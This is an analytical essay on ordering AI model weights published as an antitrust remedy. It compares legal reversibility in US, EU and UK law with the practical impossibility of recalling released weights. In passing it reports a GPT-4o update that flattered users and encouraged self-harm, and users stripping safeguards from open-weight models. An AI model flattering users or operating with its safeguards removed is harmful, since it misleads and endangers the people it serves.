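# Releasing AI Model Weights as an Antitrust Remedy, and Access Remedies That Can Be Reversed

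## Access remedies and model weights

An access remedy is an order that makes a firm let its rivals use something it controls. Courts and competition authorities have ordered access to patents, software and data, either to restore competition in a market that a firm monopolised illegally or to keep a merger from reducing it. In artificial intelligence, the thing most worth sharing is often the model itself, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file, the code to run it and enough computing power can use the model without asking the firm that made it.

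An authority facing an AI monopoly might therefore order the monopolist to publish its model's weights for anyone to download. Rivals would get a working model at once, and nobody would have to police the terms on which the monopolist dealt with them. But antitrust orders expire, courts revise them when markets change, and appeal courts sometimes overturn them. A court could cancel an order to publish weights, but people who had already downloaded them would still have working copies.

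### What an antitrust remedy is for

An antitrust remedy should repair the market rather than punish the firm, as a fine does. American courts work from four aims: to free the market from the anticompetitive conduct, end the illegal monopoly, deny the firm the fruits of its violation, and leave no practices in place that are likely to produce a monopoly again. Government lawyers restated these aims in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) for the case over Google's advertising technology (the software that auctions ad space on websites). Leonie Brinkema, the federal judge in that case, ruled in September 2026 and, according to the Department of Justice (2026), accepted all four aims and rejected Google's argument that ending a monopoly is not a proper goal. However, Miller and Sandrock, in *Defaulting to the Status Quo*, call the Supreme Court's general statements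 on monopoly remedies "somewhat in conflict".

Under *Merger remedies* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first looks for remedies that it is highly confident will restore the competition a merger would remove. It then tries to pick the least costly and intrusive of these. An authority following this approach would turn to publishing weights only if no milder remedy worked. Irreversibility would presumably count against a remedy at the second step without ruling it out by itself.

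Lawyers distinguish structural remedies from conduct (or behavioural) remedies. A structural remedy changes who owns what, as in divestiture, the forced sale of a business. A conduct remedy leaves ownership alone and regulates how the firm acts, for example by capping its prices, banning exclusive contracts, or requiring it to deal with rivals on equal terms. The usual argument for structural remedies is that they don't need ongoing supervision. The Department of Justice supported this argument by quoting a 1961 Supreme Court opinion, which said that policing an injunction would probably involve courts more deeply in private business than a simple order to sell. Judge Brinkema was not persuaded, and ordered Google to connect with competitors' products and share data with them for six years instead of breaking it up. The government had asked for fifteen years, as Montoya (2026) recounts in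 *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*.

Access remedies normally count as conduct remedies, since the owner keeps the asset, but they fit that category poorly. The CMA separates "controlling" remedies such as price caps, which fix an outcome, from "enabling" ones such as access, which are meant to stimulate rivalry. The law firm Ashurst, in its summary of the CMA's guidance, notes that a licence of intellectual property can have an effect similar to a structural remedy. The Department of Justice went further in the Google case, listing the open-source release of a piece of Google's auction software among its proposed *structural* remedies, next to the sale of Google's ad exchange. The structural category seems right for anything published, because the order requires a firm to act once and the result then persists without supervision.

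### What would change hands

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts billions of these numbers until the outputs are good. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. For example, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download in August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. At two bytes each, they would take up 240 gigabytes and fit on a cheap external drive.

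Running a model from its weights file requires code that sets out the model's structure and does the arithmetic, plus chips with enough memory, usually graphics processing units. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and an authority could order access to any of these without the others. A rival that receives only the weights gets no training data, so it cannot rebuild the model from scratch and will find it hard to train a successor. But it can run the model and fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on its own examples. That may be most of what a firm needs to sell a product next quarter.

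Access to a model comes in degrees. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the owner or a neutral host, and the rival sends requests and receives answers through a programming interface (API). Some owners also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. Under a revocable licence, a named firm holds its own copy and may use it until the owner or a court withdraws permission on stated grounds. Publishing the weights lets anyone have a copy and makes the model open-weight. Some developers publish under a licence that forbids certain uses, as the BigScience project did with its model BLOOM, but a developer can enforce those terms only against people it can find and sue.

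Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the important boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Only until then can a developer update safety filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or shut the model down. In summer 2026 the US government moved to restrict access to top systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it could do because the companies still held the models. Neither the company nor a government can take back a model once it has been released, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* points out. A licensed copy falls between these two cases, because the weights have left the owner's computers but the owner knows who has them.

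### Duty, possession and effects

Undoing a remedy can mean ending the firm's duty to share, having recipients return or destroy what they received, or reversing the remedy's effects. Those effects are the prices, products and companies that exist because of the remedy, along with any harm someone did with what was shared.

Legal reversibility is the power of a court or authority to end or change the duty it imposed. Practical reversibility is the extent to which ending the duty also ends possession and use of what the firm handed over. Both definitions deliberately exclude a remedy's effects, because courts can hardly ever reverse those and authorities do not want them reversed. The CMA prefers remedies that restore rivalry "in a lasting way". A favourite precedent of the Department of Justice is the 1956 decree that made AT&T license its patents royalty-free. Citing work by the economist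 Martin Watzinger and colleagues, the department credits the decree with spreading the transistor and so with the growth of Fairchild, Texas Instruments and Intel. No later order could have undone that growth, and nobody counts this against the decree. A reasonable goal is a remedy whose benefits last even if the court later has to take back what it made the firm share.

Price caps are easy to reverse. If an authority limits what a dominant firm may charge for hosted use of its model, the firm can raise its price as soon as the cap ends. The firm has handed nothing over that it would need to recover, so the cap is as reversible in practice as it is in law. Some effects can still outlast the cap, since customers keep the money they saved and a competitor that left because it could not match the capped price may not come back.

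Divestiture is hard to reverse. Once the sale closes, the duty to sell has been fulfilled, so cancelling it achieves nothing. The buyer owns the business and has probably moved staff, rewritten contracts and merged systems. Still, there is only one business, and the court knows who has it, so a sale back is conceivable, though expensive and rather unfair to the buyer. Antitrust law has used divestiture for more than a century despite this difficulty, so permanence alone cannot be a decisive objection to a remedy.

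Montoya reports that Judge Brinkema thought a break-up of Google's ad business too complex and too much work for the company, objected that no buyer had committed, and considered that AI might disrupt the web advertising market anyway. Montoya is scornful of most of this and argues that the market looked stable only because a monopolist had captured it. She may be right about Google, but judges should give more weight to doubt about where a market is heading when an order is harder to undo.

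How easily a data-sharing remedy can be reversed depends largely on how quickly the data goes stale. Brinkema's order requires Google to share real-time data with competitors in its ad auctions. This data is most valuable at the moment of the auction, so competitors lose most of the benefit when the sharing ends. After a one-off transfer of historical records, the recipients still have the data, but there are few of them and the court knows who they are, so it can order them to delete it. Removing what they learned from the records is much harder, especially if they trained a model on them.

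A court can fully lift an order to publish model weights, but it has almost no practical way to reverse the release of weights already published. When the duty ends, the firm may take down its download page and keep its next model to itself, so an order to publish every new model remains reversible for models not yet released. For a model already released, Bengio and colleagues find no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove the files, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone rehosted or stored. Undoing a divestiture involves one buyer, whereas undoing a publication involves an unknown number of holders, many of them in countries where the court's orders carry no force. The original owner still has its own copy but has lost exclusivity, which no one can restore.

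A price cap stops saving people money once it ends, but published weights keep producing new effects for as long as people find the model useful. Some of these effects are good for competition and some may be dangerous, and the court that ordered the release can no longer control them.

### Has anyone ordered it?

As of early December 2026, no court or competition authority seems to have ordered a firm to publish model weights. The 2025 judgment in the Google search case, which Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes as a six-year framework, exempts Google from sharing its trained models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported Federal Trade Commission investigation of the chip designer Arm, and Justice Department inquiries into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open models. Those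 matters concern chips and distribution, and are still some way from any remedy.

Many people have recommended open models as an answer to market concentration. Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, told a conference in September 2025 that building on open models "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", as Bloomberg Law reported in *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025). An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August presents open weights as part of widening access and encouraging competition. JD Vance, then a US senator, supported open-source AI and warned that big technology companies wanted regulation that would entrench them, according to Fortune (2024). These statements all praise developers who choose to publish their weights, and compelling a firm to do so is a much bigger step.

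The closest thing to a request for compelled release is the open-source proposal in the Google advertising case. The Department of Justice wanted Google to release its "final auction logic", the code that decides which ad wins a space on a web page, under an open-source licence. The industry group Prebid was ready to administer it, and the department cited Supreme Court cases that recognise compulsory licensing as an antitrust remedy. There was little dispute that the release was feasible. Google's own engineers had estimated that it would take four years at most, a government expert said two, and Prebid's president thought six months would be enough. Google offered instead to share data that would let publishers see how the logic worked, which it said would avoid the "damage and unworkability" of open-sourcing it. Brinkema rejected the open-source proposal along with the divestitures in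 a two-page order of September 2, 2026, as PPC Land reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

If she had granted it, the public code would have outlasted both the six-year term she chose and the fifteen years the government wanted. That hardly matters for auction code, which a stranger could at worst use to run an ad auction. Permanent release is a more serious concern with a capable general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues report that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model far more easily than from a closed one, and then use it for harmful purposes without oversight.

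## How antitrust orders are limited, monitored and changed

When a judge orders an antitrust remedy, nobody knows for certain how the market will respond. Competition law has several ways to limit the harm from a mistaken remedy. Courts and authorities must fit the remedy to the violation, a requirement known as proportionality. They also usually set an end date for the order, appoint someone to check that the firm complies, and keep the power to change the terms later.

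These controls developed around orders that regulate a firm's behaviour for years, such as a ban on exclusive contracts or a duty to license patents. An order to publish a model's weights requires a single act, after which most of the controls have little left to apply to.

### Proportionality

A court must decide whether a remedy is proportionate before ordering it. In the United States, the plaintiff proposes remedies, both sides present evidence, and a judge chooses. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the test in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the opinion accompanying his final judgment on Google's search monopoly. He wrote that a remedy needs factual support, and that proving a firm broke the law does not entitle the government to every measure that might increase competition. Mehta rejected a complete ban on Google's payments for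 distribution because he expected it to harm third parties. He declined to make Google share advertising data because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that this would help competition.

Mehta followed a 1961 Supreme Court decision under which, once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve all remaining doubts about the remedy in the government's favour.

That rule is fair for an ordinary order because the firm broke the law and should bear the risk of an error, and because it can ask for relief if the remedy proves too harsh. Both reasons are weaker when the order requires publishing model weights. Some of the risk falls on people who broke no law, such as victims of fraud committed with the model, and relief from the order would not undo the release. A judge could still resolve doubts about competition against the monopolist while demanding firmer evidence about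 harm to outsiders. Mehta's refusal to ban all payments suggests that courts already take some account of outsiders.

In the European Union, the Commission finds the violation and chooses the remedy, and the EU courts can review its decision. Article 7 of Regulation 1/2003, the main law on enforcing EU competition rules, allows only remedies that are proportionate to the infringement and necessary to end it (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *How effective have EU antitrust remedies been under Regulation 1/2003*, 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells describes structural remedies as a last resort under the same article. The US Department of Justice classed the release of Google's auction code as structural. If publishing model weights also counts as structural, the Commission would first have to consider whether hosted access or a licence would work as well.

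Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains a similar test. The CMA can set conduct requirements, which are rules written for one firm with substantial and entrenched power in a digital market. The rules must be proportionate to aims such as fair dealing and open choice.

A court has to consider proportionality before it orders a model published, because the test has no effect on a model that is already public. Proportionality therefore has to be the main limit on an order to publish, even though the court applies it when it knows least about the results. The court could still use what it learned from one release when deciding whether to require another.

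### End dates

Until the late 1970s the US government often obtained antitrust judgments with no end date. In 1979 the Department of Justice began including a sunset, a date on which a judgment ends automatically, usually ten years after it begins. The older judgments stayed in force. In April 2018 the department counted nearly 1,300 of them and announced that it would try to end those that no longer protected competition. It assigned a lawyer to review each judgment and posted the candidates for termination online. The public then had 30 days to comment before the department went to court.

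The Department of Justice started in Washington with a motion to end 19 judgments. One was a 91-year-old consent decree (a judgment whose terms the parties agreed to), according to Wolters Kluwer's *Housekeeping Continues at the Antitrust Division*. The department argued that courts should end any judgment more than ten years old unless there was a compelling reason to keep it. Some firms had already done what the judgment required, most of the defendants had probably ceased to exist, and much of the prohibited conduct was illegal anyway.

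Judges seem to have readily agreed to end old judgments. Courts in Washington and Virginia granted the early motions, and the department filed dozens more in May 2019. In *In re Termination of Legacy Antitrust Judgments*, a magistrate judge recommended ending 37 judgments aged 32 to 120 years, and nobody had objected. In *USA v. Chicago Tribune-New York News Syndicate, Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended another judgment with a one-paragraph order.

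A sunset limits an order's effect only if that effect depends on what the firm keeps doing. An order to publish one model would meet one of the department's grounds for termination almost immediately, because the firm would have done everything the order required. The sunset would matter only for supporting duties, such as keeping the documentation current or fixing faults in the published code, and ending those duties would affect rivals who had come to rely on them.

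The mismatch is worst for interim measures, which the Commission can order before it has finished an investigation. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 requires urgency, a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition, and evidence that shows an infringement at first sight. The official text (European Union, 2009) limits such measures to "a specified period of time", which the Commission can renew if necessary. A temporary order to publish weights would have a permanent effect, and it would rest on less evidence than a final decision. In 2025 the Commission also sought views on ordering interim measures without a full hearing, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2025). That reform might be sensible for an order to keep supplying a customer, but it would be a bad way to decide on a permanent release.

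### Monitoring

The best-documented example of monitoring comes from the case against Microsoft. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its Windows monopoly. The final judgments of November 2002 banned various practices and included an access remedy, which required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange data with servers, so that other companies' servers could work with Windows. Licensees needed technical documentation to use the protocols. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *State of New York, et al. v. Microsoft Corp* (2008), everyone involved expected this documentation by February 2003 at the latest.

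The court appointed a technical committee of three experts, on the plaintiffs' recommendation, to help enforce the judgments. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe its work in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search*. By 2006 the committee and its staff had 40 people, with offices near Microsoft's. They read source code, interviewed employees and tested new versions of Windows before release. A project that began in 2005 compared Microsoft's documentation with the actual traffic between computers to find where the two differed. The committee also gave Microsoft seven days to address high-priority errors and 17 days to address medium-priority ones. This led to the closure of hundreds of outstanding problems.

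The documentation still ran years late. Microsoft had projected that it would take nine months, but the company had never systematically written down how its protocols worked, and some of the engineers who knew had left. Its own team on the project grew from 10 people to 800 by late 2008. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who supervised the judgments, called the committee one of their most successful aspects, but she also wrote in January 2008 that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the documentation requirement. Both statements can be true, because without the committee the court might not have known how bad the documentation was.

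Monitoring the publication of weights should be much easier, because the firm already has the file and runs it every day. A monitor could check that the download is complete, that it runs with the code supplied, and that it is the model the court ordered the firm to publish. The last check is needed because a firm could publish a smaller or compressed version that performs worse than the one it sells. The monitor could compare a digital fingerprint of the published file with one taken from the firm's own servers. If the formats differ, it could give both versions the same inputs and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next word. This is more reliable than comparing finished answers, which depend partly on chance. These checks might take a few weeks.

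Once the model's weights are public, the monitor can supervise only the original owner. An American injunction binds the defendant, its employees and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloads a public file is normally none of these, so the monitor has no right to enter the stranger's offices or inspect how they use the model. It could still study the market from outside by counting new products or tracking reported misuse, and it could check whether the owner was punishing customers who switched to a rival's version. If it found a downloader using the model for fraud, it would have to report the fraud to the police.

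Mehta faced a similar problem when deciding who could receive Google's search data. The plaintiffs proposed auditing any recipient that aroused suspicion. He preferred to make every recipient requalify each year, because an audit tends to begin after the damage is done. Requalification works because Google can stop sending data to a company that fails. It would not work for a public download, which has no recipients to qualify.

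Releasing weights also has some appeal for courts because it leaves them little to supervise. The Supreme Court has warned judges against imposing a duty to deal that they cannot reasonably supervise, and Judge Mehta quoted that warning. An order for hosted access, by contrast, means years of argument about prices, speed and downtime.

### Changing an order

The U.S. Supreme Court developed the test for changing a decree in three cases, and the party asking for the change wanted something different in each. The earliest is *United States v. Swift & Co* (1932). In 1920 the five largest American meatpackers had agreed to a consent decree that broke up their combination and barred them from selling groceries, among much else. Ten years later Swift and Armour asked the court to relax the decree, arguing that the food industry had changed. The lower court let them sell groceries wholesale, and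 the government appealed.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo confirmed that courts can change a continuing injunction, even if the parties consented to it and its text reserves no such power. He distinguished orders that protect settled rights based on nearly permanent facts from orders that supervise changing conduct, which are "provisional and tentative". The packers' decree was provisional, but Cardozo still refused to relax it. A defendant would have to show "grievous wrong evoked by new and unforeseen conditions", and the packers could not, because they were still big enough to starve out weaker grocers. In 1929 Swift and Armour had each sold more than $1 billion of goods, while their thirteen main competitors together sold $407 million.

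Two justices dissented. Pierce Butler pointed out that the packers were earning very little, and added that the government could have the restrictions restored if trouble returned. His second point is a good argument for experimenting with an order when a court can restore the old terms, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to publish something, because publication can't be undone.

The second case concerned a decree that was too weak. In 1953 a court found that United Shoe Machinery had monopolised the market for shoe-factory machines. The government wanted to split the company into three. Instead, the court ordered the company to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, limit leases to five years, and license its patents at reasonable royalties. Both sides were to report after about ten years. On January 1, 1965, the government reported that the company still dominated the market,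 and asked the court to divide it in two. The trial judge refused, citing *Swift*.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp* (1968). It held that *Swift* prevented defendants from escaping a decree that had not yet achieved its purpose, but did not prevent the government from seeking more relief when a decree had failed. If the 1953 terms had not restored workable competition, the trial court had a duty to find stronger ones, because "A decade is enough." The parties then agreed on new terms, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts entered in *United States of America v. United Shoe Machinery Corporation* (1969).

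In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a non-antitrust case, a Boston sheriff had inherited a consent decree that promised one inmate per cell in a new jail. He wanted to house two per cell because the number of inmates had risen. The Supreme Court decided that "grievous wrong" was too strict as a general test for modifying consent decrees. The party asking to modify a decree must show a significant change in facts or law, and the new terms must suit that change. Ordinarily, the party cannot rely on something it actually expected when it agreed to the decree.

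*Rufo* interpreted Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court relieve a party from a final judgment if the party has already satisfied it, if it rests on an earlier judgment that has since been overturned, or if "applying it prospectively is no longer equitable". The word "prospectively" limits this last ground to the firm's future obligations, so it does not cover weights the firm has already published.

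### How the Microsoft decree was extended

The Microsoft judgments were due to expire on November 12, 2007. When it became clear the documentation would be late, the government and Microsoft agreed to extend the licensing requirement by two years. CRN's *Microsoft Judge OKs Antitrust Extension* reported that the deal left room for a further extension to 2012. Most of the other provisions, including bans on retaliating against computer makers and on certain exclusive contracts, still had their original end date.

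In October 2007 a group of states asked Judge Kollar-Kotelly to extend the whole decree to November 2012. They relied on *United Shoe* and argued that she had broad discretion to make the decree achieve its purpose. Microsoft relied on *Rufo*. It also pointed out that it had mostly complied with the expiring provisions, and warned that companies would stop settling cases if plaintiffs could change the end date afterwards. The judge extended the expiring provisions to January 31, 2008 while she considered the motions.

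She ruled on January 29 that the states had met both tests. The late documentation met the *Rufo* test because it was a significant change from what everyone had expected in 2002. It also met the *United Shoe* test because it had kept the decree's provisions from working together as intended, which prevented the decree from achieving its main aims.

The judge thought that the *United Shoe* test would have justified an extension to 2012, but the *Rufo* test required her to fit the change to its cause. She therefore extended nearly all the expiring provisions only to November 12, 2009, when the licensing requirement was due to end. She preferred to review the need for supervision in steps and left open the possibility of another extension. She also stressed that the extension was not a punishment. The Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft’s Compliance with the Final Judgments*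 (2011) shows that the parties were still reporting on compliance in January 2011, more than three years after the original end date.

This is how a reviewable order is supposed to work. The court made a guess in 2002, learned that part of it was wrong, and adjusted the rest. It could do this because most of what it had ordered had not yet been done.

### Review in the European Union and Britain

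European authorities have more specific powers of review, many of which are set out in legislation. Under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can close a case by making a firm's commitments legally binding. The firm can later ask the Commission to change or lift them because the market has changed, as Mondaq explains. The regulation has no equivalent clause for orders under Article 7.

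The Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, imposes a standard list of duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers, without requiring proof of an infringement. The Commission can then tell a particular gatekeeper how to comply by issuing a specification decision. It can also suspend a duty or exempt a gatekeeper from it. In Britain, the CMA first designates a firm as having strategic market status and then sets conduct requirements for that firm.

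| Decision | Grounds for making or changing it | Duration and review |
|---|---|---|
| EU commitments (Regulation 1/2003, Article 9) | The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the firm breaks its promises, or the firm supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information | The Commission may set a term |
| DMA specification (Article 8) | The Commission can reopen it if the facts change materially, the information was faulty, or the measures do not work | No automatic end date |
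| DMA suspension (Article 9) | Compliance would endanger the viability of the gatekeeper's EU business, because of exceptional circumstances beyond its control | Review at least once a year |
| DMA exemption (Article 10) | Public health or public security | Review at least once a year |
| UK conduct requirement (2024 Act) | The CMA has to keep compliance and effectiveness under review, and can revoke or replace the requirement after consultation | Ends with the firm's designation, which lasts five years unless the CMA renews it |

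The Commission can reopen a DMA specification that does not work. This power resembles the one in *United Shoe*, but without the ten-year wait. If a DMA duty ever extended to model weights, the public security exemption would be the obvious safeguard, but the Commission would have to grant it before the weights were published.

These rules may change. The Commission completed a review of the DMA on April 28, 2026, which the European Parliament (2026) took into account in a later resolution, but the review does not itself amend the law. Regulation 1/2003 is also due for reform. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* lists amendments from 2004 and 2006, which dealt with air and sea transport, and a consultation on new changes that closed in October 2025. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported a plan to publish a proposal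 by the end of September 2026, with agreement among member states no earlier than 2027. On that timetable, the existing Articles 7, 8 and 9 will apply until at least 2027.

An authority that had ordered publication could still use these powers to add new duties, such as paying for research into misuse of the released model, but it could not move to a milder remedy for that model. In *United Shoe*, the court tried modest terms first and considered harsher ones when they failed. An authority could escalate to publication in the same way, but it could not reverse that step.

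### When reviewable orders fail

The orders that courts could revise often came late, lapsed too soon or accomplished little while they lasted, which could be read as an argument for publication. United Shoe faced stronger terms only in 1969, sixteen years after a court found that it had a monopoly. A court suspended the meatpackers' decree from May 1925 to May 1929 at the request of a fruit cannery that wanted to keep selling to Armour. Most of the Microsoft decree would have expired before the documentation existed if the states had not intervened.

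A brief opposing that intervention, published by the Department of Justice, argued that a court should not extend a judgment that had supposedly proved "completely ineffective" in the hope that it would start to work. The argument has some merit, because more time alone won't fix a useless order. But if courts generally accepted it, a firm could avoid an extension by making sure the order failed. The better approach, which comes from *United Shoe*, is to replace the failed terms with stronger ones.

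Enforcement in Europe has been no better, according to Arnao and colleagues. When the Commission required Google to offer Android users a choice of search engine, Google made rival search engines bid for places on the screen and took two years to adopt a more effective design. The French competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments it had made to news publishers, and faulted it for failing to cooperate with the monitor. Some contributors to the paper have an interest in strict enforcement because they work for companies with a stake in the Google remedies, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, but the examples are still hard to dismiss. Arnao and colleagues conclude that a monitor has to look for evasion from the start, because a dominant firm profits from every month of delay.

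Publishing the weights would avoid much of this. A company can drag out writing documentation for years, but it would struggle to explain why it could not upload a file it already uses. Once the file is public, the company can't degrade it, raise its price or wait for the order to expire. A disadvantage of reversible remedies is that they give the monopolist more opportunities to resist.

Publishing a model's weights would save time only in enforcement, because it would come after the same trial as any other remedy. That advantage also applies to only one model at a time. AI models age quickly, and rivals that received this year's best model might need next year's to keep up. If so, the court would have to order a series of releases. For each one, the firm could argue about whether a new system counted as a successor, whether a specialised version fell under the order, and when an unfinished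 model was ready. The court would need a monitor, an end date and a way to change the terms after all.

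## What cannot be undone once weights are published

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. That August the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. If evaluators had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses the two releases to show how much control a developer gives up by publishing weights, and puts downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

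If a court ordered publication, the owner would lose control over the weights. Hosting sites, licences and the cost of computing power would still restrain some users, and the court should know which ones before it issues the order.

### Upload and download

Suppose a court orders a firm to publish its model on Hugging Face. Until the firm makes the page public, it can still correct the files and the court can still suspend the order. After that, anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download a 240-gigabyte file in about half an hour. If the court suspended the order the next morning, the firm could delete the page, but thousands of people would probably already have copies of a popular model.

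The owner loses the controls that came with hosting. People who run their own copies have no account that the owner can ban, and their requests don't go through the owner. The owner can offer fixes, but Bengio and colleagues point out that the owner cannot guarantee anyone will adopt them, and that products built on the model inherit its flaws. Filters that screen questions and answers for harmful content are usually separate programs, so users can leave them out.

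A publisher can ask people to identify themselves and accept a licence before they download. The court would then have a list of the first recipients and could write to them, but the list would not include anyone they passed the file to.

### Copies and descendants

Once weights are published, users soon upload copies to other sites, which is called mirroring. A site can delete the copies it hosts, and a court can order it to if the site is within its reach, but users tend to upload them again elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, has deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users had meanwhile copied many of its models of real people to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, just a few users seem to have uploaded much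 of the material, and one of them mentioned ties to a project for archiving Civitai.

Other users compress the model with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper machines. Using half a byte per weight instead of two shrinks a model with 120 billion weights from 240 gigabytes to 60, usually with some loss of quality. The compressed file has a different digital fingerprint from the original, so a hosting site that searched only for exact copies would miss it.

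The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, measured the redistribution of models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. It found 3,471 such models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of them, about 2.4 per model. Most of the people who made the copies had not made the models. Three accounts had produced 52% of the copies, and one has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But 10a Labs concludes that the models persist anyway, because other accounts and sites also carry them.

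Fine-tuning a model produces descendants with different capabilities. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those eighteen. If IBM deleted its original, all 146 would remain, and most of their makers had never worked from IBM's file.

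Users can also merge models. In the simplest method, each weight in the merged model is an average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

w = a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂

Two models can be merged by averaging their weights, with the first parent counting for, say, 70% and the second for 30%. The parents must share the same structure, so people usually merge descendants of the same original model. If a court ordered someone to delete the first parent, it would then have to decide whether the order also covered the merged model.

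A court would first have to find out that the merged model was derived from the published one. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, according to earlier research that *modelDNA* (2026) cites. The site relies on uploaders to name the parent, and many don't. *modelDNA* can work out a model's ancestry from samples of its weights and estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. At least ten papers between 2024 and 2026 found traces of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. A court could use such evidence against a company that denied using the published model, if it could obtain the company's weights. The method doesn't help find someone who runs a copy privately.

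### A withdrawn model that stayed available

In 2022 the AI company Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on images from LAION, a huge public index of pictures on the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION contained links to sexual images of children, and that an older version of Stable Diffusion was the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway deleted the model's page in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still up. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

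People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the previous month, making it the site's most popular image generator. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) welcomed the deletion but reported that the model was still available on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. A Civitai spokesperson said the site would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

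Runway's deletion broke some software that had been fetching settings from the deleted page. Nair, a developer, posted a workaround. Anyone with a saved copy could carry on as before, and everyone else could point the program at another copy. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive page that a user created after the deletion, links to one such copy, which is easy to verify because its digital fingerprint matches that of Runway's file. The page also links to a lower-precision version. Large organisations have hosted converted versions too, including Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* for Apple devices and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov* for Intel's software toolkit.

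A determined government could have had more copies taken down than Runway, which removed only its own page. Apple would presumably remove its conversion if a court ordered it to, and a court might have forced Civitai to act. The model would then have been harder to find, but copies would have remained on private computers, and there must have been a great many of those after 6 million downloads in a single month. Few reasons for removing a model are as strong as a link to child abuse images, so a court that wanted to recall one because the market had changed could expect much less cooperation.

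### What a licence can still do

Many developers publish under the Apache License 2.0, a standard open-source licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b. It gives every recipient a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The patent licence is too, except that it ends for a recipient who sues over patents in the licensed work. A developer who regrets the release can use different terms for its next model, but a company that already has the released model and follows the licence can keep selling products based on it. Laufer and colleagues found that Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence, which is also permissive, together make up over 60% of the licences that models on Hugging Face report.

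If an appeal court overturned an order to publish weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, the owner might argue that the licence should end too, because the owner had been forced to grant it. Recipients would reply that they had relied on the word "irrevocable" in the licence. A court could avoid this dispute by requiring a public licence that ends if the order does. Companies would then know the risk before they built on the model, although some would probably decide not to build on it.

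Licences can also restrict how people use a model. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 banned various harmful uses. In it, the licensor also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but nobody can do either to a file on a disconnected computer. The owner would have to show that it has rights in the weights even if it could find and sue a violator, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects them.

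Laufer and colleagues found that models adapted from other models tend to carry more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Changing the licence doesn't cancel the original owner's rights. But a company using a model three steps removed from the original may not know that it is breaking a licence, and a judge might hesitate to punish it.

### Which users can still be stopped

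| Control | While the owner hosts the model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | The owner can cut off a customer | Lapse, because users need no account |
| Usage monitoring | The owner can examine requests | Lapses, apart from what researchers can observe from outside |
| Forced updates | The owner can change the model for everyone | Lapse, because each user decides whether to update |
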